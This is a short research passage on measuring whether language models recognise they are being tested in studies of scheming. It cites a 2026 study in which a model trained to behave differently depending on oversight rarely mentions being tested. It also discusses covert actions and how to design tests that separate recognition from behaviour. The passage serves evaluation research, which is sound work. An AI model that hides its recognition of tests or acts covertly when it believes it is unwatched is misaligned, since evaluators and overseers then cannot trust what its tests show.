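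Researchers therefore need to measure recognition in both the trained model and its control. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes three ways to do this. Two search the model's written reasoning, one with a classifier and the other with a list of phrases such as "this is a test". The third adds five yes-or-no questions to the end of a finished task and averages the answers.

In that study, a separate judging program looked for signs that a model recognised it was being tested. It found them in 6% to 23% of cases for the original model and the control, but in at most 1% for a model trained to behave differently depending on oversight. Training can thus change how often a model mentions being tested, and researchers who ignore this when comparing models may mistake the change for a difference in behaviour.

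It would help to report covert actions separately for cases where the model did and didn't recognise the test, provided each group has enough cases. Even then, the two groups would differ in more than recognition, because the tests a model recognises are probably more artificial and may give it less reason to act covertly. A stronger test would keep the task the same and change only the clues that the model is being tested.
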